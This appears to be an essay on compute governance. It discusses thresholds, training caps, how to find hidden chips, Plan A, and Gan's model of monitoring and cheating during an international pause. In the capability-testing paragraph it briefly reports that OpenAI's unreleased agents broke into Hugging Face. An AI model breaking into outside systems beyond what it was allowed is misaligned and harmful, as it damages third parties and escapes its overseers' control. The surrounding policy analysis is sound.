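The simplest way to keep a compute threshold current is to revise it regularly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes an expert panel that could change the threshold quickly, using capability tests to set it. But the panel must first decide whether the threshold should cover the leading developers or a fixed level of danger. Even with annual meetings, the threshold could be five times too low for the first aim, or three times too high for the second, by the time the panel met again.

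Regulators could instead base duties on capability tests. A test measures a model's abilities, whether they came from training compute, a better algorithm or longer reasoning. However, nobody can test a model before it exists, and a model can do harm before its release, as when OpenAI's unreleased agents broke into Hugging Face. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also rejects tests as the main trigger because they can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for.

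A threshold can also apply to companies, based on their revenue or spending on AI research. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) discusses such thresholds as alternatives to compute, noting that reinforcement learning and inference have made pre-training compute a worse guide. A company threshold covers everything a large developer does, including work on models it never releases. But it misses a small company that trains a dangerous model cheaply, and it can burden a large company whose models are harmless. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* considers general thresholds of this kind undesirable for now.

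The same report suggests using training compute, if at all, as an easy first filter for deciding whom to examine more closely. I think this is the best use of it. If crossing the threshold leads only to a notification and a test, setting it too low does fairly little harm, and the test results can determine whether heavier duties should apply. The Commission can also designate models itself, which is useful because a dangerous model may have used too little compute to cross the threshold.

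### From thresholds to caps

Some proposals would forbid training runs above a certain size. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) wants to prevent AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, while allowing powerful tools that people can control. He proposes capping training compute at 10^27 FLOP and also capping the compute used to run AI. Both caps would be enforced through the law and through security features built into chips.

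MIRI's proposed treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is much stricter. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. A coalition led by the United States and China would locate existing chips, track new ones and inspect how their owners use them. People could keep using existing models.

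Scher and colleagues would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s could perform 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, but would need about five years to reach the banned level of 10^24. The limit on small clusters is therefore consistent with the ban, provided algorithms don't improve. If algorithms improved 3x a year for two years, a run of about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP could produce a model as capable as those the ban was meant to prevent, and the same 16 chips could complete it in under seven months. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms, which is harder to police than chips.

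The treaty's proponents accept that it would give up some benefits of AI, end the American lead, impose costs on industry and risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and that the political will for it does not yet exist. They still consider it worthwhile because they regard even a 10% chance of human extinction as unacceptable. A reader who thinks the risk is far smaller, or that alignment is likely to succeed in time, could accept these facts and still reasonably reject the treaty.

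Barnett, who also works at MIRI, argues that governments should at least keep the option of such restrictions. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, so a country could delete a dangerous model and still be unable to prove that no copy remained. Controlling dangerous models is therefore much easier before anyone trains them. His recommendations are meant to demand little now and to preserve the ability to act later.

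### Finding the chips

A cap works only if each country can check that its rivals are obeying it. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals and divided the problem into three tasks: watching the chips in declared facilities, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding hidden ones. They expect the first two to remain possible as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, since inspectors can cut the power to a declared facility and only a few companies make the essential parts of AI chips. Finding hidden chips becomes impractical first, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings.

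Satellites can reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The table shows how long 10,000 H100s would take to reach each limit at 40% utilisation.

| Limit | FLOP | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues: approval needed | 10^22 | 42 minutes |
| Scher and colleagues: ban | 10^24 | 3 days |
| EU: duties begin | 10^25 | 29 days |
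| California and New York: duties begin | 10^26 | 9 to 10 months |
| Aguirre: ban | 10^27 | 8 years |

A developer with a hidden facility of this size would find it very hard to exceed Aguirre's cap but could exceed MIRI's in a few days. MIRI's stricter cap leaves a larger margin of safety if inspectors enforce it, but to do so they would need sales records, informants and intelligence services as well as satellites. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the owners of hundreds of thousands to millions of the remaining chips are unknown, so some of those chips could be in hidden facilities.

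### Plan A and the proposals to pace development

Other proposals would slow AI development without stopping it indefinitely. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) presents "Plan A", a scenario that the group recommends but does not predict. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments did not act. Instead, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause development in 2035 once AI has reached the level of the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would also make laboratories more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries.

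According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the governments would trace 98.5% of AI chips, and the necessary verification technology is one to two years away. If the untraced 1.5% were a share of the 30 million H100-equivalents in operation in 2026, it would amount to 450,000, and a country that secretly gathered them all could repeat Grok 4's training run in about a month. So inspectors would also have to stop anyone from gathering the untraced chips.

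Semafor reports that supporters of faster AI development reject the plan's premise that superintelligence is likely to destroy humanity. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects more specifically that the plan explains in detail how governments would see each other's compute, but not how they would decide what to allow. Inspectors can report a training run, but someone still has to judge whether it is safe enough.

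Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of the same year also favour a slower pace. Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside laboratories, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its competitors. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, suggested that even before any treaty, a government could limit research and development to 20% of a company's compute.

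The main objection to all of these is that if one country slows down and its rival doesn't, the rival may take the lead. Scher and colleagues think an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan examines this objection with a mathematical model that simulates a leading country and a follower six months behind. At full speed, the leader needs 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If both countries race, the simulated chance of catastrophe is 80%.

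Some domestic rules make this worse. One rule requires laboratories to use a model from some months earlier for their research, much as Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new model to build a better one. In the simulation, a longer delay lowers the risk from the leader alone from 75% to 68%, but raises the total risk to 87% when the follower keeps racing. The delay slows the leader mostly near the end, when AI is most dangerous, and gives the follower time to catch up. Limiting capability research to 5% of compute throughout and giving 25% to safety lowers the total risk to 41%.

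That comparison depends on the assumption that the first country to finish removes the danger from the other. Without that assumption, the risk is 99% with racing, 97% with the delay and 86% with the limit on research. The inputs are invented, but the simulation shows that a rule that reduces risk in one country can increase it overall.

### Gan's model of a pause

If both countries pause, neither falls behind by complying, but each may be tempted to cheat. Gan therefore asks how much time the leader would have to respond if the follower secretly resumed work.

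A follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader. Copying slows as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy. If the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed, it catches a paused leader in

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ

Here δ is the fraction of the remaining gap that copying closes each month, and u is the ratio of the follower's progress from copying to its progress from its own research at the start. Suppose the follower is six months behind and initially gets four-fifths of its progress from copying. Then u is 4 and δ is 0.8/6, or 0.133, so the catch-up time is about 12 months. This is twice the original lead because the follower has to close the last part of the gap mostly through its own research.

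In Gan's full model, compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, though neither country uses it to improve its AI. A country that cheats later therefore has more chips to cheat with. The follower needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months if it begins cheating at month 24.

Gan then works out whether the countries would pay for enough monitoring to prevent this. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2. If its rival discovers the cheating in time, the rival restarts its own programme and the cheat gets only 1.0. Where p is the chance of discovery, cheating stops being attractive when

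p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 = 2.5

This gives p = 0.7/2.2, or 32%. Monitoring leads to an average of m discoveries per month, so the chance of at least one during a catch-up time of w months is 1 − e^(−m × w). For that chance to reach 32%, m × w must be at least 0.383, so m has to rise as w gets shorter.

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The catch-up time must therefore be at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months.

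| Month of the pause | Catch-up time in months | Discoveries needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 18.9, the payoff falls below the 1.0 from racing, and the countries have no reason to continue. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last until month 31.8 of a planned 36-month pause, after which too little time remains for a country that cheats to catch up before the scheduled restart. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never agree.

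Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, and took the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgments, so these dates are not estimates of how long a real treaty would last. They also change a great deal with the inputs. If a country takes two months to restart its programme, cooperation ends at month 10.9. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months from the start, and no agreement is possible at the original monitoring cost.

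Cheating may also achieve less than the model implies. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the beginning overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts and still reaches the final stage first. Cheating is therefore worth the risk only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps for military use.

However, a 32% chance of discovery means that 68% of attempts would succeed. That risk of discovery may deter a government that calculates as Gan assumes, but it would not reassure a rival that fears losing everything. Cutting the success rate to 10% at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what either country would pay for.

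### What slower compute growth would change

As long as unused computing capacity accumulates, a country that breaks an agreement later can move faster than one that breaks it earlier. This doesn't depend on the invented payoffs. How quickly the danger grows depends on how quickly countries add chips.

Gan gives a separate formula for two countries with equal capability and compute. If cheating is decisive only after it yields 12 months' worth of normal progress, cooperation lasts 12.4 months with the original inputs. With the growth rates from the three compute scenarios instead, and a pause long enough for cheating to be worthwhile, cooperation would last about 11 months if compute grows 5x a year, 17 months at 2.5x and 35 months at 1.5x. Slower compute growth would therefore make a pause easier to maintain, and would also delay the systems that might require one.

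Countries could also slow the growth in compute deliberately. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include limits on chip production. If compute stopped growing when the pause began, the catch-up time in Gan's model would no longer shrink. It would also be somewhat longer than 12 months, because that figure assumes the follower keeps adding chips while it catches up. Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years, so it would need either such a limit or monitoring that improves quickly enough to keep up with the growing stock of chips.
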